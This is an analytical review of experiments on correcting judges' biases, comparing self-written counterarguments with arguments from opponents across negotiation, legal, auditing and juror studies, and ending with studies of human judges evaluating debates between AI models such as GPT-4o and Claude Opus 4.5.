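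The hardest question for the arbitrator is what made people stricter, because the trick led them to believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues give more weight to the disagreement, and they note that people are also lenient with other people's arguments when they like the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) lend support to this view with an experiment in which people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. However, they expect a distrusted speaker to have trouble getting listeners to make the effort to follow the argument at all.

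A judge who writes a counterargument to her own view doesn't want it to be true. If people are lenient towards anything they wrote, the arbitrator will go easy on her own objection about the undated photographs, and writing it herself has an advantage over hearing it from the tenant. If they are lenient only towards conclusions they like, she will be as hard on her own objection as on his. Nobody in these two experiments had to judge an argument they had written but didn't want to be true, so the results don't show which possibility is right. The quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues hint at the second. People wrote objections to their own answers, and how strong they rated an objection had almost no relation to how confident they stayed.

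If disagreement is what makes people strict, the arbitrator could also write her reasons for siding with the landlord and then read them as if a colleague had written them to defend a ruling she opposed. She would then scrutinize the case for her own leaning, which she is otherwise least likely to do. But it would be hard for her to sincerely read the reasons as a colleague's without the deception used on the participants, and about half of them saw through it anyway.

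### Whom the arguments are for, and whose they are

Some experiments compare different instructions for producing arguments. They can't show whether producing beats receiving, but they help explain why producing sometimes fails.

In 2012 Pablo Briñol, Michael McCaslin and Richard Petty had people generate arguments to convince either themselves or someone else. Trying to convince themselves changed people's attitudes more when the arguments went against what they already thought, while trying to convince someone else changed them more when the arguments supported it. The researchers' explanation was that people put more effort into persuading an audience they expect to resist. If so, telling an arbitrator who leans toward the landlord to "convince yourself that the landlord may be wrong" should work better than telling them to write something that would convince a colleague.

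Asking a judge who can't think of objections to imagine what the other side would say can backfire. In three preregistered experiments with more than 2,700 people in total, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker found in 2019 that participants who took the perspective of someone on the other side before generating that side's arguments became less open to the opposing view than participants who just generated the arguments. This seems to be because the perspective-takers produced arguments that fitted the imagined opponent's values and clashed with their own. The effect was weaker when they imagined an opponent who shared their values in general.

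Suppose the arbitrator thinks tenants tend to be careless. If she is asked what this tenant would say, she may write "he'll say that a stain is no big deal", which she finds easy to dismiss. If she is asked why the landlord might be wrong, she may write that the bill includes work on an undamaged part of the floor, which bothers her because she cares about honest accounts. The first answer sounds more like what an opponent would say, but it does less to correct her bias. Imagining an opponent therefore seems a poor substitute for having one, and may work less well than simply asking her to think of reasons against her view.

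Catapano and her colleagues' result also helps address the hand-tailoring problem in the yoked experiment. If an argument's fit with a person's values matters this much, some of the power of Greenwald and Albert's self-written arguments probably came from their content, not just from the act of writing them.

### Rebuttals written and rebuttals read

In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that students who had read a defence of a belief held on to it better when it was later attacked, at least in the short term, than students who had written one. The beliefs were ones that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some of the defences refuted arguments against the belief. McGuire's explanation was that people have no practice in defending beliefs that nobody attacks, so they write poor defences.

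But McGuire and Papageorgis measured resistance to a later attack. Their method succeeded if people didn't change their minds, which is almost the reverse of correction. An arbitrator who reads a good rebuttal of a tenant's case before the tenant speaks may be harder to mislead, but if she was wrong to begin with, she is also harder to correct. The part of the result that carries over is that people given a ready-made argument may be better prepared than people who have to build one without practice.

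*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) reports the closest test of the two methods as corrections. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. For example, an arbitrator might learn that a landlord's photograph of a stain shows a different flat, but still believe in the stain because she has already worked out how the tenant must have caused it.

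Siebert and Siebert had 366 people read about an invented study which claimed that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, then told them the study had never taken place. The main analysis covers only the 251 who still leaned towards the claim more than they had at the start. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view (counter-explanation), and another read three such arguments (counter-speech). A third group read an explanation of belief perseverance and a warning about it, with no arguments about firefighters, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

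The table shows average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that attitude to risk makes no difference and higher numbers favour the risk-takers.

| Group | At the start | After the retraction | After the treatment | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counterarguments (61 people) | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.78 |
| Read counterarguments (60) | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | −0.12 |
| Read a warning about the bias (65) | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.76 |
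| Unrelated questionnaire (65) | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 1.19 |

Writing counterarguments removed about a third of the bias that remained in the control group, while reading them removed all of it, with a slight overshoot that could easily be chance. Compared with the control group, writing reduced bias by 0.43 standard deviations and reading by 1.36. Siebert and Siebert didn't test the two directly against each other, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two effects don't overlap.

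The evidence that writing helped is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.017, right at the threshold that Siebert and Siebert had set to allow for several comparisons, and they had been checking the effect size as the data came in, which makes borderline results less trustworthy. The warning also worked as well as writing three arguments did. The writing group had received a second reminder that the study was invented and a suggestion that the opposite might be true, and those two sentences may explain much of the effect. The result for reading is far too strong for these concerns to matter much.

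However, each group in the experiment also used some of the other group's method. The writing group saw one example of a counterargument before writing their own, and the reading group had to spend time considering the three arguments and think of others. If people find it easier to think of further arguments once they have been given a few, then some of the success of counter-speech is due to self-generation. A judge might do better with both methods than with either alone, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

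The experimenters also didn't match the arguments participants received with the ones they produced. The experimenters had time to write three good arguments, while participants had to come up with theirs on the spot about a subject most had never thought about. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some participants may not have tried and others may have found it difficult, but they measured neither effort nor the quality of what people wrote. In the earlier model's terms, *g* was probably low. To find out how low, they could have given each participant's arguments to another participant, as Greenwald and Albert did. If those readers had improved as little as the writers, the problem would be the arguments, whereas a much larger improvement would mean it was the act of writing them.

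The topic also kept *d* low. Few people have strong feelings about whether cautious firefighters do well, and the counterarguments came from researchers who hadn't taken a side. The tenant would have a harder time. Siebert and Siebert expect counter-speech to work better from a credible source and say that the results may not hold for topics people care about. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), they used a real-life issue with 876 people, 364 of whom showed the bias. Counter-speech worked again, and combining it with the warning was more effective. But that study developed only those two techniques, so it doesn't provide a second comparison with self-written arguments.

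### Which method won

Producing an argument is usually more effective than receiving one when experimenters equalise the arguments, but receiving one is more effective when they let the supplied arguments be better. The second difference looks larger. In the yoked experiment, students who argued for opposite sides ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. In the firefighter experiment, readers outperformed writers by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The experiments used different populations and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the advantage of thinking of an argument oneself is too small to make up for failing to think of a good one. The arbitrator who can't guess at the leak would therefore be better off hearing about it, even from someone she trusts a little less than herself.

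| Study | What the experimenters held equal | What still differed | Which method won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janis and King, 1954 | The topic and a prepared outline | Speakers could add or drop arguments | Producing, on two of three topics |
| King and Janis, 1956 | The script | Improvisers made more effort and could change the content | Producing, but only when people improvised |
| McGuire and Papageorgis, 1961 | The beliefs under attack | The quality of the defences, and practice in writing them | Receiving, for short-term resistance to attack; no test of correction |
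| Greenwald and Albert, 1968 | The average quality of the arguments, and roughly the time spent on them | The assigned role, and how well the arguments suited each person | Producing |
| Trouche and colleagues | The argument itself, word for word | Who seemed to have written it, and whether people thought they disagreed with it | Neither; people were stricter and more discerning when they thought the argument was someone else's |
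| *Self-Persuasion* | Random assignment to sides, on the same motions | Debaters went on arguing for their own side while they listened | Producing; an hour of opposing arguments did not undo it |
| Siebert and Siebert | The false study, its retraction and the target of at least three arguments | The quality of the arguments and the effort of writing them; each group also got some of the other method | Receiving, by a wide margin |

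## Simulated negotiations, audits, work groups and trials

People who wrote their own counterarguments in the firefighter experiment had very little information. The parties to a dispute usually know a lot about both sides, so they should find it easier to think of objections. But they want their own side to win, whereas an arbitrator is a neutral judge who has come to lean one way. A method that corrects a party's bias may not correct an arbitrator's, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

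### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) put 98 MBA students into 49 pairs. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff claiming $100,000 over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of facts, testimony and witness reports, and each knew the other had read them. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and was rewarded for a close guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each student $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the plaintiff got the judge's award of $30,560. The results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class.

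In 23 of the pairs, the students first read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. The students had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed their own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of five-minute periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
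| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

In other words, nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who made lists.

The gap between the two students' predictions in the last row measures bias much as an order effect does, because the experimenters assigned the roles at random and a student's role shouldn't affect what he or she expects a judge to decide. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the predictions are better, since both students could move towards the same wrong number.

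The ordinary pairs also had the opposing case, because it was in the file, but they still ended up $21,783 apart, which is 71% of what the judge awarded. Access to the other side's facts was clearly not enough, and it seems to have helped a lot when people had to pick out the damaging ones. This supports self-generation, although working from a file is less demanding than facing an opponent who can answer back.

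Among the students who made lists, the tendency for plaintiffs to give the higher figure mostly disappeared, but individual pairs didn't agree more closely. The published standard errors imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about $29,000 among pairs who made lists and $20,000 among the others. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the students who made lists showed no self-serving bias, which is a little too strong because, with only 23 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining average gap runs from roughly −$7,000 to $17,000.

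Yet almost all of these pairs settled, and those with a large gap took no longer than the rest. The lists must have done something besides changing predictions. My best guess is that they made people less confident in their predictions. A plaintiff who still expects $40,000, but has just written down four ways to lose, has more reason to accept $32,000.

The full instructions were also more suggestive than the part printed in 1997. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment*, reproduce an opening paragraph that told students that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who were far apart tended to end up in court. Students could have closed the gap by adjusting their answers for this, without thinking about the case. But Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that merely informing disputants of the bias changed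 nothing, because people expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves. The warning probably can't explain the result alone, but it may have made the lists work better.

Partisans tend to value an offer less because an adversary made it, but the landlord could not dismiss a list of weaknesses as the tenant's propaganda when he had written it himself. The lists were also private, so he could be honest without revealing anything to the tenant.

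### Why the opponent's case is a different task

The same researchers tried another exercise that sounds almost identical, in which disputants wrote an essay about the other side's point of view. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, a guest post based on an interview with Loewenstein, reports that the essay didn't work, whereas listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit". That phrase understates a rise in settlements from 65% to 96%. The post is a second-hand account with no numbers, so it shows that Loewenstein considered the essay a failure, but not how badly it failed.

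Theories of self-persuasion would have predicted success, because the disputants produced arguments against their own side. Greenwald's students had become more open-minded just from expecting to do this, but unlike the disputants, they were not trying to win a lawsuit.

Suppose the landlord has to write an essay arguing the tenant's side. He might write that the tenant blames a leak, feels badly treated and thinks landlords are greedy. He may report the tenant's view accurately without believing any of it, and may even use the essay to prepare his rebuttals. If he instead has to list the weaknesses in his own case, he is more likely to write that his photographs have no dates and that the floor was twelve years old. These are problems with claims he relies on, and he has to accept that they are problems to write them down.

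The list is also more relevant to the award he has to predict afterwards. For that, he needs to know why a judge might rule against him, which may have little to do with the tenant's sincere feelings. The preregistered experiments by Catapano and colleagues support this explanation, because people who imagined an opponent's perspective came up with arguments that clashed with their own values.

However, the wording of the instructions could explain some of the difference between the two tasks. The students who made lists had also read that judges' rulings tend to disappoint people, and there is no mention of such a warning in the account of the essay task.

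### Predicted awards and fair awards

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, using the same accident but raising all the sums by half to allow for inflation. The students acted as lawyers for one side, and about half of them listed the weaknesses in their client's case after reading a slightly less suggestive version of the 1997 instructions. The students then predicted the award and said what settlement they would consider fair, regardless of what the judge might decide.

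| Amount by which the plaintiff's lawyers exceeded the defendant's | Ordinary instructions | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the gap in predictions, but the control group's gap of $8,172 was only marginally significant (*p* = .07). The contrast between the rows is more convincing evidence, because the exercise had a significantly different effect on the two questions and barely changed the difference of opinion about fairness.

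The students seem to have done the exercise properly. Stark and Milyavsky read the lists and found that most gave sensible reasons, usually more than one. One student acting for the defendant wrote that his client's poor memory of the day undermined the claim that drink hadn't impaired the client. A lawyer can recognise a point like this and lower her estimate of her chances, but still think her client deserves to win.

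The landlord could react the same way. He may concede that an arbitrator will hold the undated photographs against him and still feel entitled to every dollar. This limits what the exercise can do for settlement if Loewenstein is right that people in many negotiations seek what they see as fair and will accept a loss to avoid an outcome they consider unfair. Stark and Milyavsky didn't study whether their students went on to settle.

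How much this result matters for a neutral judge depends on the question she is deciding. An arbitrator deciding whether the tenant caused the stain is doing something similar to predicting an award, because her answer has to match a fact. Deciding whether a man with a dying mother should lose his deposit is closer to the fairness question, on which listing weaknesses had no effect. But an arbitrator has no client, so her sense of fairness may be easier to change.

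Stark and Milyavsky also measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for any definite answer over uncertainty. Students who scored higher on it showed more bias towards their own side. The exercise was not significantly less effective for them, so people who dislike ambiguity can apparently still consider it when asked.

Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found a much larger bias among 166 participants acting as legal advisers. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did, and each side rated the arguments for its own position as 30% more convincing than those for the other. Jeklic tested a warning about the bias, an instruction to consider the other party's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping. In dialectical bootstrapping, people assume that their first estimate is wrong, make a second one on different grounds and average the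 two. The interventions reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, a result between the complete failure of warnings and essays in the earlier studies and the complete success of the 1997 lists.

### Lawyers who have heard the other side

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys to think of a case set for trial, name the minimum result they wanted and estimate their chances of getting it, and later checked the outcomes. According to Frenkel and Stark, half of the lawyers listed reasons they might fall short before giving their estimate, and half did so afterwards. The lawyers were generally overconfident, and those who made the list first were not significantly more accurate.

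Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people who are more invested in an outcome are harder to debias. There is some evidence for and against this. Frenkel and Stark cite a study in which MBA students predicted their own job offers, an outcome that matters a great deal to them, much more accurately after listing reasons they might be disappointed. In another set of experiments, similar prompts made people less optimistic about when others would finish a task, but not about when they would finish their own.

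Frenkel and Stark offer a different explanation, that both groups of lawyers made lists and only the timing differed. The second group wrote down their estimates before making their lists, so this is a serious flaw only if they expected the request, and anyone who read ahead in the questionnaire would have seen it. Experienced trial lawyers may also think about how they could lose without being asked, in which case they learned nothing new from making the list.

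These lawyers had presumably also heard a good deal from the other side by the time their cases were ready for trial, and they were still overconfident. Stark and Milyavsky describe a related study of 2,000 California civil trials. In 61% of them the plaintiff had rejected an offer better than the eventual result, and in 24% the defendant had. The defendants' rejections cost them about $1.1 million each, compared with $43,100 for the plaintiffs'. Some of these rejections may have been sensible gambles that lost, but losses this common and this large would be hard to explain if both sides had judged their chances well.

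Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, collected better evidence on whether opponents correct partisans, using 391 law students in groups of three. In each group, one student argued for the government in a real insider trading appeal, one argued for the defendant, and the third was the judge. In most classes, students had 15 to 30 minutes to read and ten minutes to argue, including rebuttals. Everyone then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court.

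After hearing the same argument, 50% of the students who had represented the government predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of those who had acted as judges and 20% of those who had represented the defendant. Even after listening to an opponent for five minutes, the two groups of advocates were still 30 percentage points apart. This is consistent with *Self-Persuasion*, in which competitive debaters were as far apart after an hour of argument as before it. However, every student heard an opponent, so the experiment can't show how far apart the advocates would have been without one.

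In two of the six semesters, half of the students also saw a message reminding them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the advocates was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 among those who received their roles in class and didn't see it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

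The message did seem to change students' predictions in another way. In those two semesters, 42% of the students who saw it predicted a win for the government, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Spamann suggests that the call for neutrality may have pushed predictions towards an even split. If so, some students moved towards the middle without becoming any less influenced by the side they had argued for.

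It may be easier to prevent this bias than to correct it. In earlier versions of the motorcycle experiment, students who learned their role only after reading the file showed no self-serving bias. This fits the conclusion of Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, since a reader without a side has no reason to be selective. The landlord already knows his side when he reads about the stain, but an arbitrator can read about it without having a side. This is the main reason to expect an opponent's arguments to help the arbitrator more than the landlord.

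### Investigators and auditors

A neutral judge can become selective once she has settled on an answer. Frenkel and Stark describe experiments by Barbara O'Brien in which students read the first half of a police file about a shooting, which contained weak evidence against a man called Bill Briggs. Some of the students then had to name the most likely culprit and explain why. Everyone then read the second half, which contained evidence for and against Briggs. The students who had named a culprit remembered the facts as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than the other students did, and wanted to pursue more lines of investigation against him.

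In a second experiment, students who named a suspect and then explained why they might be wrong were no more biased than students who had never named anyone. This is among the most encouraging results for an arbitrator, because O'Brien's students had no client and had formed their view only a few minutes earlier. It also suggests that asking judges for a first verdict can create part of the bias that the counterarguments then remove.

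Auditors are in a similar position when they notice something odd in a company's accounts, such as an unexpected rise in profit margins, and the first explanation they hear comes from the company's managers. In experiments Vicky Heiman published in 1990, auditors rated the original explanation as less likely after considering alternatives, whether they thought of the alternatives themselves or the experimenter supplied them. This is close to a comparison of self-generated and opponent-supplied counterarguments, but the experimenter, unlike an opponent, had no interest in the answer, so auditors had little reason to be suspicious of the alternatives they were given.

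Lisa Koonce's 1992 experiment is sometimes cited alongside Heiman's but made a different comparison. Auditors wrote reasons why a suggested cause might explain unusual figures, and some also wrote reasons why it might not. Writing reasons for the explanation made it seem more likely, and writing reasons against it reduced this effect. The auditors produced all the reasons themselves, so the experiment compared self-generated arguments for and against an explanation, with none supplied by an opponent.

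In both cases, the judgments moved away from the auditors' initial explanation. Some extra doubt is probably healthy because managers have an incentive to offer innocent explanations, but the shift alone doesn't show that a bias was corrected.

A 1994 study by Derek Koehler held the alternatives constant, which Heiman's comparison of the two sources did not have to do. As Frenkel and Stark summarise it, people who generated their own alternative hypotheses were less overconfident than people who were given the same hypotheses to evaluate. One reason may be that people who have just thought of three possible causes realise that there could be a fourth, while people who are given a list of three may assume that it is complete. The tenant's account of the leak could likewise lead the arbitrator to assume that the stain came either from him or from upstairs, when it might have come from the landlord's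 own radiator.

Mediators, who help the parties reach a settlement but don't impose one, can supply counterarguments without being opponents. In Frenkel and Stark's account, a mediator might ask one party how a judge would see his behaviour, or point out that a piece of evidence will probably be admitted. Mediators often do this in private meetings, where they can challenge one side without seeming to favour the other. The landlord might take "your photographs have no dates" more seriously from a mediator than from the tenant, and he doesn't have to think of it himself. Frenkel and Stark also suspect that constantly raising doubts on both sides makes mediators less biased, but they leave this as a question for research.

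### Assigned and sincere opposition

Work groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned view. Knowing that the role was assigned seems to have been enough to weaken the effect.

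It is partly reasonable to treat the two differently, because sincere disagreement is evidence in its own right. Suppose the arbitrator is 80% sure that the landlord should win, and a colleague who reaches the right verdict 70% of the time has independently decided for the tenant. Before hearing a single argument, she should reduce her odds from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1

which is a probability of about 63%. If the colleague is arguing for the tenant because someone tossed a coin, she should stay at 80% until she hears what he has to say. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nemeth and her colleagues measured how well people thought about the problem. An argument can prompt the same ideas whether or not the speaker believes it. People may simply make less effort to answer someone who is playing a part.

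Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on group and individual decisions gives a more favourable picture of assigned opposition. People made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a complete rival plan on opposite assumptions, had no clear advantage over the recommendation alone. Similarly, disputants benefited from looking for weaknesses in their own case but apparently not from setting out the opponent's. The studies had different tasks and outcomes, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

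The two findings are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned critics with no critic, while Nemeth compared them with sincere critics. An AI debater that is told which side to argue is an assigned critic. A judge who knows this learns nothing about who is right from the debater's being on the tenant's side, and she may also take its arguments less seriously.

In a two-sided debate she has the same reason to discount both debaters, which sounds harmless. In fact it favours whatever she believed at the start. Suppose she leans towards the landlord by 6 points, his debater's argument is worth 2 more, and the tenant's is worth 10. If she gives both arguments full weight, she ends up 2 points on the tenant's side. If she discounts both by half, they move her by only 4 points, and she still finds for the landlord. (These are invented numbers, and Nemeth's groups were not listening to two assigned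 advocates.)

### Judges and jurors

In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind published the trial experiment closest to the arbitrator's situation. Before the trial, they gave some participants an expectation about the defendant's guilt. The participants then heard the case either from two opposing advocates or from a single presenter who covered both sides. The expectation influenced verdicts less when opposing advocates presented the case.

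This supports the view that opponents can correct a neutral judge. It also suggests that having two advocates has some value beyond ensuring that both sides are mentioned, since the single presenter did that too. But the experimenters had created the bias shortly beforehand, so it was probably weaker than a belief held for years. They also compared two ways of receiving arguments, and nobody had to think of reasons why the expectation might be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked as well.

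An opponent can also make judges doubt the wrong things. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound for some jurors and flawed for others. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the research methods, the kind of exchange courts rely on to expose bad science.

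The opposing expert led to more guilty verdicts, but didn't make jurors better at distinguishing sound research from flawed research. Jurors became more sceptical of expert testimony in general. Similarly, an arbitrator who hears one plumber blame the tenant and another blame the pipes might conclude that plumbers will say anything for money. That would be sensible if she couldn't tell which plumber was competent, but she would be ignoring useful evidence if the second had pointed to a specific mistake she could check.

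This kind of scepticism sways correct judges about as easily as mistaken ones, so the ratio *c*/*h* in the earlier formula is close to 1. Accuracy then improves only if more than half of the judges were wrong to begin with. Thibaut and his colleagues measured whether a known bias shrank, while Levett and Kovera measured whether jurors could tell good evidence from bad. An opponent can reduce a bias without helping jurors make that distinction.

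The side that speaks first may also influence its opponent. In German criminal trials, the prosecutor recommends a sentence before the defence does. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported in 2005 that people with legal training who played the defence asked for longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded a longer one. The prosecutor's demand anchored the defence's recommendation, just as the experts' estimates of the dented car had been anchored, and part of the prosecutor's influence on the judge came through that recommendation.

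The party who spoke last here was influenced by the other side's figure, although having the last word is usually an advantage. For example, a tenant may offer $500 to settle a damage claim if the landlord demands $1,200, but only $200 if the landlord demands $600. The landlord has then influenced both figures, though the arbitrator thinks they are independent views of what the damage is worth. She could ask each party to submit a figure before seeing the other's, and write down her own before she reads either.

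## AI debates with human judges and with model judges

Several hundred people have now judged debates between AI systems. In most of these experiments they gave a verdict both before and after the arguments, so researchers can count how many judges an opponent corrected and how many it misled. But none of the experiments asked human judges to write counterarguments, so nobody knows whether these judges would have done as well by arguing against themselves. The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from AI judges, which can criticise their own verdicts or receive criticism from another model.

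### Human judges with views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges by their views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Judges read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, then said whether it was true and how sure they were. They then read three rounds of argument, either from two copies of GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) on opposite sides or from a single GPT-4o consultant. The models could cite scientific sources, and judges could question them. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the arguments.

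| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

People with mainstream views were barely more accurate than sceptics at the start, presumably because someone can believe that masks work without knowing how a cloth mask compares with a surgical one. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical judges more accurate. Among the sceptics, debate's final lead over consultancy was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

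The averages combine judges who began right with judges who began wrong, and the two groups differed greatly. The counts in the next table are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the judge heard | Wrong judges who switched | Right judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| A consultant arguing against the judge's answer | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
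| A consultant arguing for the judge's answer | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |

When judges heard an opponent and no reply, three quarters of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, far more than in debate, but half of those who were right switched to the wrong one. Wrong judges switched 1.5 times as often as right ones, which was not enough to raise accuracy. In debate, judges also heard a reply to the opponent. The reply prevented some corrections but many more mistakes, so wrong judges switched about 2.9 times as often as right ones.

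If the arbitrator is wrong to favour the landlord, she is more likely to change her mind when she hears only the tenant than when the landlord can reply. But if she is right to favour the landlord, his reply keeps her from being talked out of it. A consider-the-opposite instruction might also talk her out of a correct view, because the three reasons she would write go unanswered unless she answers them herself.

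The last row of the table is the study's only evidence on whether judges correct themselves. Nobody argued against these judges' answers, yet 31 of 225 changed their answer. Some may have thought of objections or found the consultant's case suspiciously weak, while others may have been careless. Of the 31 changes, 17 were to the right answer and 14 were away from it, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

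Confident judges were harder to correct. Debate changed the minds of 62% of wrong judges who had rated their confidence at 40 or less out of 100, but only 33% of those who had rated it above 70. More confident judges need stronger evidence to change their minds, so this difference needn't be due to stubbornness.

### Human judges on unfamiliar science

In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, rather than a topic like COVID-19, which people may already have argued about for years. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge picked one of two more specific statements, rated their confidence, read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (an Anthropic model), and picked again.

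Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) before debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it, so at least 15 of the 54 judges who began wrong must have switched to the correct answer. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two judges out of 80.

This result favours debate less clearly than it seems to, because the debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group, before anyone had read an argument, and finished only 9 points ahead. Chance could easily produce a 9-point gap in groups this small. If the debate group's low start was partly bad luck, its judges might have moved back towards 50% just by thinking again. That would explain little more than half of their gain, but the experiment can't measure it because no group answered twice without reading arguments in between. Such a group would also have shown how well judges correct themselves unaided.

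In another condition, the final question was about a different part of the same topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after it, a difference that could also be due to chance. If the improvement is real, the debate changed the belief behind the answer, and Oeberst and Imhoff think debiasing should target such beliefs.

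Some judges also had to produce arguments. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Other judges exchanged short written messages with two AI models, one arguing each side, and their accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which was not a significant change. These results suggest that talking a debate over adds little to reading it. They are weaker evidence about consider-the-opposite, because nobody told the judges to argue against their own view, and most people in a discussion defend it.

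### When the AI is usually right

People who use AI systems generally expect them to be right, so the bias to correct is the judge's trust in the AI. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a convenient experimental baseline, but it doesn't match that expectation. Recchia and colleagues studied this trust with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

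Participants first made a guess and said how likely it was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read a one-turn debate with one AI-written argument for each answer. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for participants who saw no debate. The model alone scored 75%. The 4-point difference between the groups was not significant, and neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answer.

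The debate seems to have helped when the model was wrong. In the extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues report that people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate in those cases than people who hadn't. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the arguments had made no difference on the three questions the model got right, the overall lead of 4 points would amount to 16 points on the fourth. A larger gain on the fourth would mean that the arguments lowered average accuracy on the other three.

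There are signs of such a loss. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% without the debate. This caution was often misplaced because the model was right three times out of four. That may be why Brier scores were worse with the debate (0.376 against 0.329 without it). These scores are probably on a scale twice as large as the one used earlier, because people who are right 73% of the time could hardly score so badly on the earlier scale.

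Participants sometimes found the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer to the right one. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from separate replies, or did both. The instructions had prompted their doubt by suggesting ways to cross-examine the model, but the evidence still came from the model.

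A larger experiment more closely resembled consider-the-opposite. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and let them check the answers online. Half the freelancers also received questions written by GPT-4 that could help expose errors in its answers. These questions had no overall benefit. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, as Oeberst and Imhoff's theory would predict. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about longer debates.

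### Letting judges choose whom they hear

An arbitrator has to hear both sides, but people who use an AI system to explore an issue often choose what they read. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 40 people explore topics such as abortion and universal basic income with two systems. One searched the web and listed arguments for and against in two columns. The other staged a debate between AI-generated personas that users could add or replace. Participants stated their opinion before and after, and an eye-tracker recorded what they read.

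The debate system did no better than the two-column system. With either system, people spent slightly more than half of their reading time on arguments against their own view, and their opinions shifted by similarly small amounts. The comparison even favors the debate system, because Shi and colleagues left out the sessions in which people had picked personas from only one side.

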